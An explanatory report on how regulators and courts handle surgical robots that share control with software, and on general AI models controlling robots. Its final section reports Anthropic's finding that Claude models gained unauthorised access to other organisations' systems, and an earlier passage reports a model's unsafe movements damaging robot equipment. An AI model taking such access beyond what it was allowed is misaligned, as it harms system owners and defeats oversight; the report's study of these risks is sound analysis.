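More guidance should follow, since *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA has put surgical robots and AI among its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The new documents may refer to AI as "Super Intelligence", or SI, because federal agencies now use that term in place of "artificial intelligence" under a September 2026 executive order. The FDA notes that both terms may appear during the transition. The new term also covers ordinary medical software, so it doesn't mean that a device has superhuman abilities.

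### Autonomy and the consequence of an error

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other output. The paper covers any device in which generative AI is integral to the output or function, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A surgical robot controlled by a vision-language-action model seems to qualify. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists showing a risk score and prescribing medication among the paper's examples.

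The FDA proposes to judge risk on two axes. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the first as what the device does, from giving information to acting entirely by itself. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The table applies both axes to a gallbladder operation, but its grades are illustrative and not the FDA's own.

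| Function | Activity | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Label the cystic duct on the screen | Gives information | Severe if the surgeon trusts a wrong label |
| Move the camera | Acts under supervision | Usually a delay |
| Clip and cut after the surgeon approves each target | Acts with approval | Severe |
| Clip and cut without asking | Acts alone | Severe |

Unlike a scale of autonomy levels, this two-axis scheme takes account of what the robot is working on. It also shows why software can be risky even if it doesn't move anything. But neither axis measures how often the software is wrong or how often a supervisor catches its mistakes.

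#### Testing software like a trainee

Nobody can test every input that such a device might encounter. The FDA is therefore considering a competency assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors are trained and evaluated. In the first stage, benchmarking, testers would assess the device's clinical knowledge, safety and ability to generalise without using it on patients. In the second, clinical confirmation, they would check that it performs as intended under real or realistic conditions.

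The second stage would not always require a full clinical trial. According to Mondaq, the options range from running the software on old patient records to a prospective study. One option, shadow deployment, would be easy to apply to surgery. The software runs during a real operation and records what it would have done, while the surgeon performs the whole operation. Researchers could then count how often it would have clipped the wrong tube, without putting anyone at risk.

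However, software in shadow mode doesn't control the robot, so its mistakes don't affect the next image it receives. If it would have gripped the gallbladder badly, that image still shows the surgeon's good grip. The test can reveal wrong choices but not whether the robot would recover from them.

The comparison with doctors also has limits. A trainee who can clip a vessel can almost certainly pick up gauze and put it on a bleeding site. The model that was best at clipping in Sun and colleagues' simulator never completed the gauze task. Examiners can infer a good deal about a person from a few tasks, but they would need to test software on each task they intend to allow.

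#### Monitoring after approval

The FDA is also asking whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, Mondaq reports. This makes sense for rare injuries, since measuring them takes more cases than most manufacturers could study beforehand. But the first patients carry the risk, and monitoring has to be good enough to find the problem. The FDA's existing database of incident reports easily misses failures of supervision. A robot that recorded every operation, including near misses, would provide much better evidence.

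Some manufacturers will build their devices on another company's model, which that company may later change. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a voluntary file through which model developers could give the agency confidential information. The device manufacturer would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective. For a surgical robot, the simplest protection would be to keep a fixed copy of the model, so that it doesn't change without a new test.

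None of this is policy yet. The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026 and expects to keep its existing risk-based approach, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Formal guidance is due to follow.

### Software that changes after approval

Manufacturers often want to retrain their software once they have more recordings. Normally, they need a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, the method for making and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

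For a robot that identifies the cystic duct, a plan might allow retraining on new recordings but no new kinds of operation. The testers would use cases that the network had never trained on. An average score would not be enough, as this invented example shows:

| Test cases | Authorised version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary gallbladders | 873 correct (97%) | 891 correct (99%) |
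| 100 badly scarred gallbladders | 85 correct (85%) | 75 correct (75%) |
| All 1,000 | 958 correct (95.8%) | 966 correct (96.6%) |

The retrained version is better overall but worse in the cases where surgeons most need help. A good plan would reject it, or restrict it to ordinary cases if the software could reliably identify them.

Repeated updates can also cause a kind of predicate creep within one product. If each version may be one percentage point worse than the last, performance could fall by five points after five updates. The plan should therefore compare every update with the version the FDA authorised. American law already applies this principle between products, since only the version that predates any changes under the plan can serve as a predicate for a later device.

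A plan is best suited to improving a function that the FDA has already examined. An update that removed the need for a surgeon to approve each cut would change the robot's risks and the surgeon's role, so it should need a new submission even if it changed only a few lines of code. Plans are harder to write for software that keeps learning during use, since there may be no fixed version to test. The Society of Robotic Surgery lists how to validate such models among its questions for regulators.

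### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. An independent organisation called a notified body, rather than a government agency, assesses all devices except most of those in class I. Teleoperated surgical robots are usually in class IIb. A manufacturer may use clinical data from an equivalent device, but for class III it needs a contract with that device's maker that gives it full access to the technical documents. Competitors rarely want to share these, so a long chain of comparisons is harder to build than in the United States.

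One of the Regulation's classification rules puts a treatment device in class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. The rule gives closed-loop systems and automated defibrillators as examples. A robot that mills bone to an approved plan would probably fall outside the rule. A robot that identifies the cystic duct and then clips it might fall under it, though a manufacturer could argue that recognising a duct is not a diagnosis. If notified bodies rejected that argument, a robot that decides what to cut would fall in a higher class than one that only makes the cut.

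The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. These include medical devices that contain AI as a safety component, or are themselves AI systems, and need a notified body's assessment. Manufacturers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly;
- stay aware that they may trust it too much;
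- ignore or override its output;
- interrupt it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The Act ties the amount of oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and context, so it doesn't ban autonomous surgery. But its requirements are harder to meet during an operation than they appear. A surgeon who knows the danger of trusting the robot too much may still react too late, and stopping the robot may not be safe while a vessel is bleeding. Besides a working stop button, a manufacturer would therefore need either evidence that surgeons can notice a typical error in time to prevent the injury, or a robot that waits for approval before each cut.

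Amendments in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment. Factory robots should get equivalent requirements through the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. The AI Act has its own version of a change control plan. If the manufacturer specifies a change in advance and includes it in the first assessment, making that change later doesn't require a new assessment.

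### China

China's National Medical Products Administration puts keyhole surgical robots in class III, its highest, even when a surgeon controls every movement, so adding autonomy can't move such a robot up a class. The regulator can only require extra evidence for the autonomy when it reviews the individual product. In the United States, a change of class can lead to a different review route with stricter requirements.

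China has gone further than the United States in authorising remote surgery. In April 2025, the manufacturer MicroPort MedBot announced that China's regulator had approved its Toumai robot for remote operations. Hospitals must also follow national telemedicine rules from 2018, under which one hospital invites another to help treat its patient and the two agree on their responsibilities. The approval lets surgeons operate from further away without allowing the robot to make more of the decisions.

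## Who is liable when a person and a robot shared control?

If someone is hurt while a person and a robot share control, a court may have to decide who pays. Suppose a patient's main bile duct is cut during a robotic gallbladder operation. What the patient has to prove, and against whom, depends on whether the surgeon moved the instrument, the software helped to steer it, or the software acted while the surgeon watched.

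### Negligence and product liability

To prove negligence, the patient has to show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent person in that position, and injured them as a result. A bad outcome isn't enough, because even careful surgeons sometimes cut the main bile duct. The patient usually needs an expert to explain what this surgeon did wrong, such as clipping before getting the critical view of safety. A hospital can also be negligent, for example by letting an unprepared surgeon use the robot, and it generally has to pay for its employees' negligence.

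In a product liability claim, the patient has to prove that the robot was defective, meaning badly made, unsafely designed or sold without adequate warnings, and that the defect caused the injury. Under strict liability, the maker has to pay even if it took all reasonable care. The details vary between countries and US states, so the table gives only typical claims.

| Who controlled the instrument | Against the surgeon | Against the hospital | Against the maker |
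|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | A competent surgeon would not have made this cut | It let an unprepared surgeon operate | The robot did not follow the surgeon's hand, or the warnings were inadequate |
| Surgeon and software together | The surgeon's own command was careless | It did not train the surgeon to work with the software | The software steered wrongly, and the cut would not have happened without it |
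| Software, with the surgeon watching | A competent surgeon would have stopped the robot in time, or not used it on this patient | It gave the surgeon other duties, or ignored earlier errors | The software was not as safe as the law requires |

### When the surgeon moved the instrument

A lawsuit over pure teleoperation is much like one over ordinary surgery. If the instrument moved as the surgeon directed, the robot has no obvious defect, and a claim against the maker will probably be about warnings. Under the learned intermediary rule, which many US states follow, a maker can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who knows both the product and the patient.

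The rule was at issue in a Washington State case about a da Vinci robot. In 2008, Scott Bildsten used the robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. Bildsten had done at least 80 prostate removals by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Intuitive, the robot's maker, advised surgeons to start with simple cases, to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt the patient steeply head down. Taylor had an index of 39 and had undergone three lower abdominal surgeries, and Bildsten did not use the steep tilt because of Taylor's weight. Taylor's rectal wall tore during the operation. He never fully recovered and died about four years later.

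The hospital and the surgeon, Bildsten, settled before the trial, and the jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning him. The state's Supreme Court threw out that verdict and ordered a new trial. Justice Owens (2017), in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, explained that the learned intermediary rule covers only warnings meant for the patient. The hospital had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it, so Intuitive had to warn the hospital separately. The court also held that strict liability applies to claims about inadequate warnings.

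The Washington Legal Foundation (2017), a pro-business legal group, objects that a warning to the hospital could not realistically have helped Taylor, because the surgeon was the one using the robot. That seems too strong, because a better-informed hospital might have required more training. This hospital approved surgeons after two supervised operations, while others in the state required three or four. But one or two extra operations might not have changed much, since experts testified that surgeons need 150 to 250 to become confident with the robot. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the decision an outlier that other states are unlikely to follow.

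The ruling also left Intuitive with a strong defence. At the new trial, it could still argue that the surgeon's negligence was a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the link between the maker's fault and the injury.

### When the surgeon and the software both steered

Blended control makes it harder to prove whether the surgeon or the software caused a cut. Suppose their commands have equal weight. The surgeon commands a movement of 2 millimetres away from a duct, and the software commands 4 millimetres towards it. The instrument moves 1 millimetre towards the duct and cuts it. On video, this looks like the surgeon's mistake, but without the software the instrument would have moved away.

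If the surgeon and the software both command 2 millimetres towards the duct, the instrument moves 2 millimetres, just as it would if the surgeon were steering alone. The software has the same weight as before, but this time removing it would not have prevented the injury. So a weight of 0.5 doesn't mean half the blame should go to the software. A court dividing compensation between the parties would also consider how careless each was, and whether the surgeon pushed harder because the maker had promised that a virtual fixture would stop the instrument.

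The software may also come from a different company than the robot. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues warn in *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation* that American rules leave it unclear which company is responsible for the device's performance and for monitoring its safety.

### When the software acted and the surgeon watched

If the software made the cut, the surgeon can be negligent only by supervising it poorly, approving the wrong target or using the robot on an unsuitable patient. The patient would have to show that a competent surgeon could have prevented the injury. If the instrument reached the duct faster than anyone could react, a claim based only on the surgeon's failure to stop it should not succeed.

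The remaining party to sue is the maker, but one wrong cut doesn't prove that the software was defective. A robot that cuts the wrong tube less often than surgeons do might legally count as reasonably safe. In that case, the patient could be seriously injured and have no claim against anyone. American law also blocks most state-law claims against the maker of a device that has gone through premarket approval. Most surgical robots haven't needed that approval so far, but if greater autonomy means they do, patients could find it harder to sue the maker just as its software takes over more of the operation.

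### The moral crumple zone

The surgeon might still get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people may wrongly hold someone responsible for an automated system when that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

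One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot had not malfunctioned by the standards of its certification, which left only the pilots to blame. A surgical robot that clips the wrong tube could escape blame in the same way, because every motor and sensor would have worked. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of an Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the software had also failed to recognise the victim. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she was partly at fault.

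Some evidence suggests that this tendency is general. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites studies in which people blamed humans for crashes even when automation had limited their ability to intervene. The law may add to the problem, since nobody can collect compensation from software. If jurors assign 15% of the blame to the software, someone else has to take that share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examines how mock jurors reassign it. It also discusses holding the organisation that deploys the software liable for the whole share, as an employer is for an employee. For a surgical robot, that organisation would presumably be the hospital.

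The main reply to Elish is that patients are safer with a named person in charge. Surgeons who will have to answer for the result have a reason to turn down unsuitable cases, keep their skills up and stop the robot early. Without such a person, the hospital, the robot's maker and the software company can each blame the others. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on drone swarms in disaster relief, addresses both dangers. It calls for a responsible human or institution that understands the system, and for duties that investigators can trace to several parties.

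The reply is convincing for anything the surgeon can control, such as choosing the patient or checking the target before a cut. It fails for a cut that nobody could have stopped, because the threat of blame doesn't make people react faster. For those cuts, the named party should be the maker or the hospital. Negligence law already supports this because it judges surgeons by what a competent surgeon could have done, so the greater danger of unfair blame may come from settlements, jurors' instincts and damage to the surgeon's reputation. In the Taylor case, an expert called by Intuitive told the jury that the surgeon, Bildsten, had been negligent. This was a fair argument because Bildsten had moved the instruments himself and knew that Taylor was not an ideal patient. It would be much less fair if software had made the cut.

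### What changes in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) should make it easier to sue the manufacturer, especially when software controlled some of the robot's movements. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and liability doesn't depend on fault. Software counts as a product, whether it runs inside the robot or in the cloud, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. If defective clipping software from one company made another company's robot unsafe, the patient could claim the full amount from either.

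The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but with more help:

- **Disclosure:** once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence. If the maker doesn't, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
- **Broken rules and obvious malfunctions:** the court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury.
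- **Complexity:** if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The Directive mentions innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples, and the patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict this defence.

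As under the old rules, the maker can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the surgeon. If defective software and a careless surgeon together caused €500,000 of damage, the patient could recover all of it from the maker, which could then pursue the surgeon under national law. Warnings don't make a defective product safe, and makers must allow for foreseeable lapses in concentration. A robot that is safe only if the surgeon never looks away could therefore count as defective. The maker also stays liable for defects that arise later through its updates or machine learning under its control.

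Robots already on the market stay under the old rules from 1985, and the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years, according to The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An update that let an older robot clip by itself might count as a substantial modification, which would bring the robot under the new rules. EU countries must also put the new rules into national law, and Ireland had not published even a draft five days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In Britain, treating software as a product is still a proposal, and the Law Commission is consulting on it until January 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

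The Directive doesn't apply to services, so claims against the surgeon and the hospital still depend mainly on national negligence law. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with a lawmaker who wants new rules, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament is split. Italy has adopted its own rules, which since September 2026 have let courts order any party to an AI injury claim to disclose system logs and information about human oversight, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. When the EU AI Act has been breached, Italian courts also presume that the breach caused the injury.

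### Recordings of who commanded what

A right to see the evidence is useful only if the robot recorded it. Video alone could not have separated the surgeon's command from the software's in the blended cut above. A court would need several recordings:

| Recording | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Endoscope video | What the instrument did and what the surgeon could see |
| Positions of the handles and instruments | Whether the robot followed the surgeon's hand |
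| The software's commands and their weight | How the instrument would have moved without the software |
| Changes of control | Who was in control when the cut began |
| Alarms, approvals and stops | Whether the surgeon had a warning and time to act |
| Software version | Whether the robot was running the version that regulators had reviewed |

The recordings also need a common clock. If their clocks differ by half a second, an alarm that sounded after the cut could appear to come before it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends logging what operators could see when they approved a decision, as well as the decision itself. If the log shows only that the surgeon pressed "approve", it will look as though they checked the duct, even if smoke hid it.

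Surgical systems can already record video, sound and instrument motion, but Guzman and colleagues write that it is still unsettled who owns the data and who may use it. Surgeons may worry that a patient's lawyer will use the recordings against them. But the same recordings could also clear a surgeon who, for example, was pulling away from a duct when the software cut it.

No rule clearly requires all of this. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but for medical devices this duty starts only in August 2028. The Act doesn't specifically require separate records of the surgeon's and the software's commands. It also lets companies delete logs after as little as six months, while a patient has three years to sue after learning of the injury, its cause and who is liable. The new product liability rules don't require logs, but if a robot lacks logging that another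 law requires, the court presumes it is defective. The United States appears to have no general requirement for surgical robots to record who commanded each movement, though patients who sue can demand whatever records exist.

### What patients hear before they agree

A surgeon has to explain the important risks and alternatives before the patient consents. A patient who wasn't told about a risk can sue over that even if the surgeon operated competently, but generally has to show that knowing would have changed the decision. Under the learned intermediary rule, American patients depend on the surgeon to pass on the maker's warnings. A patient in Taylor's position would surely want to know that he was the surgeon's first unsupervised robotic case and that he fell outside the maker's guidelines. American courts disagree about whether surgeons have to volunteer their inexperience.

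"Robotic surgery" on a consent form could describe a robot that copies the surgeon's hands or one that clips a duct by itself. To make an informed choice, the patient needs to know which steps the software will perform, whether the surgeon can stop it in time, how often the software has performed those steps in similar patients, and who will take over if it fails. The surgeon should also say what the robot records and who can see it.

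A patient who consents to an operation accepts its ordinary risks but does not excuse carelessness. In the European Union, the robot's maker can't use a consent form to escape liability either, because the new Directive bars contracts from limiting what the maker owes an injured patient.

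## What does this imply for general AI that acts in the physical world?

Engineers build a surgical robot's software for one kind of job, so regulators and courts can judge it by how well it does that job. General AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, aren't built for a particular body or task, but researchers now connect them to robots. Such a model can affect the physical world in three ways. It can write the robot's program or call ready-made skills such as "pick up the cup". It can take the operator's place at a teleoperation interface, choosing each movement from the camera images. Or it can give instructions for people to carry out.

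| How the AI acts | What the AI has to do | What has to exist already | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code or calls skills | Understand the robot's software and choose the right action | A robot that can already balance and move, and often a library of skills | No skill may fit the situation |
| Takes the operator's place | Judge positions from images and choose each movement | An interface that accepts commands such as target positions | Slow decisions and poor precision |
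| Directs people | Explain the job and judge the result | People willing to do it | The AI depends on what people do and report |

### Writing the robot's program

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether Claude, the company's AI model, helped people program a robot dog. Anthropic randomly split eight employees with little robotics experience into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. Both teams had to connect to the robot's camera and laser sensor, write a program to steer it, and make it fetch a beach ball by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. The other team struggled so long to connect to the robot that the organisers gave it a hint. Two teams are too few to measure the benefit precisely, and the team without Claude had just lost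 a tool its members used every day.

Claude Opus 4.1, the model in that experiment, could not do the work alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave a newer model, Opus 4.7, the same programming tasks without human help. It took 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. A researcher still plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved the model's commands.

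Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot dog behind the ball but couldn't control its pushes well enough to bring the ball back. People using the handheld controller managed this after some practice, because they could see the ball drift and adjust the next push. The dog also came with software for walking and balancing, so the experiment shows how fast a model can learn to use an existing machine, but not that a model can teach a machine to move.

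Deciding what to do can be difficult even when the movements are simple. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on household delivery tasks with a simple robot, without testing the fine motor control that a vision-language-action model (VLA) would provide. The best model scored 40%, compared with 95% for people. Those models are a year old, so the gap may be smaller now.

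Newer models do better when they can call skills that cover a whole movement. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote tools for a simulated two-armed robot, such as a complete pick-and-place motion. Another model then looked at the scene, chose a tool, checked the result and chose again. Across five tasks and four models, success rose from 18% when the models chose each fingertip movement to 53% when they used the tools. Much of the gain came from one task, because its tools included a procedure written for it. Without that task, success rose from 22.5% to 42.5%.

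A person using the same tools succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts, so poor tools can't explain most of the models' failures. But *CaP-X* (2026) found that success rates across 12 models fell as human-designed building blocks were removed. When a model completes a task by calling skills, some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote them.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) splits the work similarly. One model plans the task and can look things up online, then sends instructions in plain language to a vision-language-action (VLA) model that moves the robot.

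### Taking the operator's place

An AI that controls a robot through a teleoperation interface has no ready-made skills to rely on. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way on 42 simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each. At every turn, the model received three camera images and the positions of the robot's two arms, and replied with where the hands should go next. Ordinary software calculated the joint movements. Nobody had trained the model further for the robot or the tasks.

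GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, compared with 19.3% for the best of the 40 specialised robot policies on the public leaderboard. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because it received a written description of each task and its scoring, and the policies did not. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9% of attempts with the same interface as Astra.

Astra's success rate varied widely between tasks. It arranged digits into the largest number 60% of the time, while no policy exceeded 5%. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best policy did 59% of the time, and it succeeded only 4% of the time across all the precision tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on real robots but stopped because it repeatedly produced unsafe or physically unreasonable movements, some of which damaged the equipment, though nobody was hurt.

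Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, investigated what such models lack. They gave eight AI agents a set of 456 hard simulated tasks and let them choose whether to control the robot directly, write a program or train a policy. GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 34% with only the robot's sensors. On 391 of the tasks, the researchers also gave it extra help that a real robot would not have:

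| What GPT-6 Astra had | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The robot's sensors | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited restarts | 53% |
| Sensors, exact state and restarts | 68% |
| Full access to the simulator | 77% |

Restarts helped more than perfect knowledge of the scene. With restarts, two-thirds of the successes started from a saved point partway through the task, so the model could retry the hard part until it worked. But a robot in a kitchen can't return to the moment before it dropped a glass. The results also come from one attempt per task, all in simulation, and real hardware could well be harder.

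The table also helps interpret other high scores. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reports success rates of 85% to 96% for an unmodified Claude software agent on three sets of simulated tasks, but the agent received the exact state of the scene from the simulator.

Speed is another obstacle. A team from the robotics company Galbot tested Astra in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). Thirty seconds of walking required 250 decisions, each taking the model about 40 seconds, for a total of nearly 2 hours 50 minutes. The simulator paused while the model worked, but a real robot losing its balance would fall long before the next command.

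In Wang and colleagues' exam, when the simulation kept running while the agents decided what to do, they nearly always wrote a program to control the robot instead of choosing each movement. Even so, Astra solved 17 of 54 tasks, down from 23 when the simulation waited. So for fast tasks, a general model may have to leave the movement to a quicker program that it can't correct in time.

Combining the general model with a specialised one can work better than using either alone. In the Galbot team's tests with simulated dexterous hands, Astra scored 16.6 out of 100 for progress through the tasks, a VLA trained on them scored 44.2, and the two together scored 61.6. The VLA proposed each movement, and Astra accepted or replaced it. Astra supplied only 12% of the movements, mostly to recover from missed grasps, dropped objects and failed placements. This is traded control with an AI model as the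 supervisor, similar to the experiments in which people with a gamepad rescued a weak VLA.

Combining Astra with a VLA doesn't always improve results. On simpler tasks, mostly picking up objects with one arm, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts alone and 46 with a VLA that had not been trained on those tasks.

### Directing people

An AI can act in the physical world without a robot by directing people. In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office while people did the physical work. People already have the dexterity the work requires, and they can notice that an instruction is dangerous and refuse. But someone who carries out one step of a longer plan may not know what the plan is for.

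There is much less experimental evidence on AI acting through people who follow its instructions than on robots. This possibility still matters for forecasts, because slow progress in robot hands would not limit what an AI could do through people.

### Will dexterity keep lagging behind software skill?

Opus 4.7 programmed the robot dog in minutes but could not nudge a ball home. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, argues that such a gap will last. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, he says, partly because people already had ways to record and transmit them. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound people need to hear to understand speech. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record touch and play it back.

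Touch provides information that a camera can't. According to Brooks, a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes a woman who could take a match from a box and light it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she took four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel the rest of her hand. When companies train robots on videos of people working, the videos show how the hands move but not how hard they press.

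Hardware and testing add to the problem. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Robots also have to practise in real time, and Zhang and colleagues found that a few bad movements can break the equipment and stop the trial.

Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't make humanoids. His argument is also narrower than his title. He told a reader that he objects to learning from ordinary cameras alone, so a robot with good touch sensors could succeed without proving him wrong.

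Another reader of the essay pointed out that sceptics once made a similar argument about language. They thought a machine could not master words without experiencing what the words refer to, but language models largely mastered them without that experience. The reader added that those models learned from an internet's worth of text, and no comparable collection of data exists for dexterous movement.

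The case against a lasting lag rests on three possible ways around that shortage:

- **Transfer from general models:** GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 25 times as often as GPT-5.5 at the same robot tasks. Ilie and colleagues likewise say that Claude's progress with the robot dog came from general improvement, not from an effort to teach it robotics.
- **Simulation:** in *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), AI models wrote programs that completed two tasks with a gift box in a simulator. Training a small VLA on 1,000 of the successful runs raised its success rate from 0% to 53%. It took about two minutes per task, compared with 29 for Claude Opus 5.5 controlling the robot step by step.
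- **Pooled robot data:** the fleet of robots that learned to pack phones from one another's attempts ended up succeeding nearly every time.

So far, these results favour the optimists when it comes to understanding a task, and Brooks when it comes to physical contact. Astra's lead over the specialised policies came from open-ended tasks and unfamiliar arrangements of objects, but it remained poor at precise work. Simulated practice should help least where the simulator is least accurate, as with soft or slippery objects. The phone-packing robots are better evidence against Brooks because they were real. However, they practised one set of tasks under human supervision, and Brooks's doubt is about whether robots can acquire human dexterity in general.

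The two sides also predict very different dates. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called it "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025, according to Scientific American. Brooks predicts that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, which means late 2035 at the earliest. People could later disagree about what counts as "minimal dexterity." Brooks expects plenty of robots called humanoids within 15 years, but with wheels instead of feet and often simple grippers instead of hands. A fairer test would be a job that needs touch, such as finding one object among several in a bag without looking.

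Forecasts of AI progress often rely on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Researchers estimate time horizons mostly from software tasks, so they are weak evidence about dexterity. Lighting a match takes a person seven seconds, but it may be harder for a robot than hours of programming are for an AI model. If the software time horizon doubles, that is no reason to expect robots to handle tasks that take people twice as long.

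### Does the model recognise danger?

A robot with better hands can also do more harm if it follows a dangerous instruction. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark (2025) gives models descriptions of situations, some based on hospital injury reports, and tests whether they recognise what would be unsafe. The results are useful, but a model that correctly identifies hot oil as dangerous can still knock over the pan when controlling a robot.

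The safety section of Wang and colleagues' exam instead scores agents on their actions, using 72 simulated tasks that pair dangerous requests with similar harmless ones. The agent has to refuse the dangerous requests and complete the harmless ones, so it can't get a good score by refusing everything. Some dangers are hidden or appear only after the robot has started. A program determines the result from what physically happens in the simulator.

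Tests like these cover errors of judgement better than errors of movement. The damage in Zhang and colleagues' real-robot trials happened even though the model seemed to interpret the tasks more reliably than it carried them out. A safe general robot would need to pass tests of both judgement and movement.

### Which lessons of surgery carry over?

Approving one task at a time makes more sense for general models than for surgical robots, because their abilities are so uneven. The approval would also have to cover the software around the model, which can affect how well it performs. In Wang and colleagues' exam, Astra solved 34% of the tasks in OpenAI's own agent software and 22% in Anthropic's.

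This approach fails when someone gives the robot an open-ended goal such as "tidy the kitchen", because nobody can list the tasks in advance. Approving each skill separately doesn't solve the problem. Carrying a glass of water and putting a glass down may each be safe, but putting that glass of water on a plugged-in toaster isn't. With 20 approved skills, there are 3.2 million possible five-skill sequences, before counting the objects involved.

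**A bounded workspace** carries over better. A limit on a robot's speed, force or reach works whatever the goal is, as long as the model can't change it. But a kitchen robot has to reach knives and the stove to be useful, so many of the dangers will be inside its workspace. Physical limits also don't stop an AI from sending messages, placing orders or asking someone to remove the limits.

A human supervisor can have time to act when the model is slow. If each decision takes 40 seconds, the supervisor can compare every proposed movement with the scene. That protection disappears when the model writes a program that runs by itself, and it will weaken as models get faster.

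An approval step also helps only if the person can foresee what the command will do. During the first robot dog experiment, the team with Claude told its robot to walk at 1 metre per second for 5 seconds. The other team's table was less than 5 metres away, and the organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off. People made that mistake, but a supervisor could easily overlook it when approving the same command from an AI. In the follow-up experiment, Opus 4.7 wrote about 1,000 lines of code, and checking them all carefully would have used up much of the time it saved.

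Surgery also has a clear end point, and the surgeon knows what the finished operation should look like. When a robot's goal is open-ended, its supervisor may not be able to tell whether an odd movement is a mistake or part of a sensible plan. For example, a kitchen robot that starts emptying a cupboard may be looking for a cloth or about to throw away the food.

### A robot on a network

A fence and a supervisor protect against a robot's mistakes in its own job, but they may not stop an AI agent from gaining access to a robot it isn't supposed to use. According to a summary on Anthropic's research site, the company published an assessment in 2026 of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. These incidents are not evidence that an AI agent has taken over a robot, but a networked robot is also a computer system, so its owner should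 plan for the same kind of failure.

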